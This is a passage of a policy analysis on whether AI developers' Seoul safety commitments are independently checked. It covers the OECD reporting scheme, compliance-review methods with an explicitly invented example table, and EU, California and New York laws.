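The G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, seven months before Seoul. The OECD launched a reporting scheme for it in February 2025. Developers answer a standard questionnaire on topics including how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first round.

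Under the OECD's official scheme, developers report on themselves in a common format. The OECD does not verify their answers or rule on whether a company has kept the code, and developers can decline to take part without penalty. The OECD presented the scheme again in New Delhi in 2026, but no published rule has added inspections.

Britain wants to pursue outside checks through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announcement does not specify who would carry out the checks, what standard they would apply or whether they would publish the results. Burnham has indicated that international principles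 should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

The G20 would be a reasonable place to seek agreement on outside checks. Its members include five of the six home governments of the Seoul signatories, all except the United Arab Emirates. As members, China and the United States would both have to agree to any checks Britain proposes.

### How a compliance review works

The accord's auditors will need a method, and Homewood and colleagues (2025) offer the most detailed one for safety frameworks. In their method, a reviewer turns the framework's commitments into checkable controls, gathers evidence on each and reports the results. Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews before the paper came out.

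Choosing the reviewer is difficult because no type of firm has all the necessary skills. The four largest accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets, but have little experience with frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models but have never done compliance reviews. Law firms are good at interviews and can sometimes keep findings under legal privilege, which helps the client more than the public. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining an accounting firm with an evaluator for a more ambitious review, but an evaluator that already earns fees for testing a company's models would have a conflict of interest.

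The reviewer can check whether each control exists, or also rate how mature the company's processes are. A minimal review skips this work and uses the framework's own wording, which is cheaper but does not clarify vague promises.

Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Published reviews could also reassure competitors, some of which tie their own safeguards to what rivals do.

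### Paragraph IV as a set of controls

This example applies paragraph IV (the promise to stop) to the imaginary company from the first section, which has a threshold for help with biological weapons. The controls and results below are also invented.

| Control | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing, a named team writes down which results would cross the threshold | The dated document; interviews with the team | Met |
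| The tests finish before the public can use the model | Test logs and the release record | Not met: tests ended six days after a public preview |
| A senior manager signs an estimate of the risk left after safeguards | The signed estimate and the test results behind it | Met |
| Staff cannot release the model without that signature | Access settings and a trial run | Undetermined: the company withheld the settings |

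The reviewer would report that the company had a procedure for stopping but released the model before completing that procedure. The missed control matters even if the final results were good, because the company did not know them when it opened the preview. This kind of review also works when no model has reached a threshold, because the test logs show whether the company tested for it.

A review's findings still need to have some effect. In the most thorough version that Homewood and colleagues propose, reviews take place every 12 months. The company publishes a summary, gives detailed results to key stakeholders in private, and delays certain development or deployment decisions until it complies in the areas that matter most. The White House accord would allow either this or the minimal version, in which the company announces that a review took place and continues as before.

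The cost of a review is a fair objection. Managers and lawyers have to spend time on it whatever the company's size, so it burdens small developers more. California's revenue threshold avoids some of this problem, but it leaves smaller frontier developers with much lighter duties.

### Which promises now have a checker

| Seoul paragraph | Nearest official duty | Who can check it | What nobody checks |
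|---|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | EU: assess and test; California: publish summaries | AI Office; attorney general | Models below the legal thresholds |
| II. Thresholds | EU Code: measurable tiers; California: describe thresholds | AI Office; attorney general | In California, whether a threshold is strict enough |
| III. Safeguards | EU: reduce risks; accord: working controls | AI Office; hired auditors | Safeguards at companies outside both |
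| IV. Stopping | EU Code: proceed only if risks are acceptable | AI Office | Any general duty to stop under the state laws or the accord |
| V. Investment | None specific to this promise | **Nobody** | Whether spending on safety keeps up |
| VI. Adherence | California: comply with the framework; EU Code: yearly self-assessment | Attorney general; AI Office | Promises kept outside the legal framework |
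| VII. Transparency | California and New York: publish | Attorneys general; New York's office | **What each home government received** |
| VIII. Outsiders' role | California: report their part; EU Code: use outside evaluators | Attorney general; AI Office | Whether civil society and the public have any role |

Officials have powers to check whether companies follow their frameworks, but web searches turned up no official finding on whether a particular Seoul signatory had done so. Most of these powers are less than a year old. An attorney general sues when there is evidence of a violation and has no duty to review every company. The AI Office is better placed to check because it receives the frameworks directly, but the Act does not require it to publish a verdict on each one.

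Nine of the twenty signatories have signed neither the EU Code nor the accord: G42, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai and 01.AI. Six were among the eight signatories with no qualifying framework at the end of 2025. Inflection AI and Magic are probably too small for the main duties under the California and New York laws to apply. The EU Act can apply to any of the nine that offers a powerful enough model in Europe, but the Commission would have little leverage over a company with no staff, assets or significant sales there. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power and could in time cover Naver and Samsung.

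The companies most likely to face an official check are therefore mostly those that had already published a framework voluntarily. Mistral AI and IBM are the main exceptions.

### Whether Seoul led to these laws

The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024, and member states gave their final approval on 21 May, the day the sixteen developers made their commitments at Seoul. The Act therefore could not have been a response to the Seoul or Paris summits, and it would have imposed duties on the developers even if the summits had never taken place.

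The Seoul commitments probably helped shape the Code of Practice, although the legal duty behind it came first. The Code's drafters worked from autumn 2024 to July 2025, while companies were publishing their frameworks. The Act required the AI Office to take international approaches into account, and the drafters adopted the same kind of document that companies had promised at Seoul. Some of the same people were also involved. Bengio, who had welcomed the Seoul commitments, chaired one of the working groups, and Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair, co-wrote the paper on compliance reviews.

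Among these laws, California's SB 53 has the clearest link to the companies' frameworks. Its findings say that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily as a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The idea of requiring them predates Seoul, however. Three months before the summit, a California legislator introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. New York later followed California with the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul's office described as building on California's law.

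The White House accord arose separately. Duball connects it to many AI cybersecurity incidents and to developers' calls to slow down, while Stan traces the idea to a conversation at a state dinner. The passages news agencies quoted from the accord mention neither Seoul nor safety frameworks. The G7 code predates the Seoul commitments. Britain has presented its proposal as a response to the danger of AI improving itself without human direction.

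California's legislators passed SB 53 seven months after the Paris summit failed to check the companies. They had a reason to mention that failure, but the gap they cited was in the developers' own reporting. There is no sign that legislators acted because of the summit's failure.
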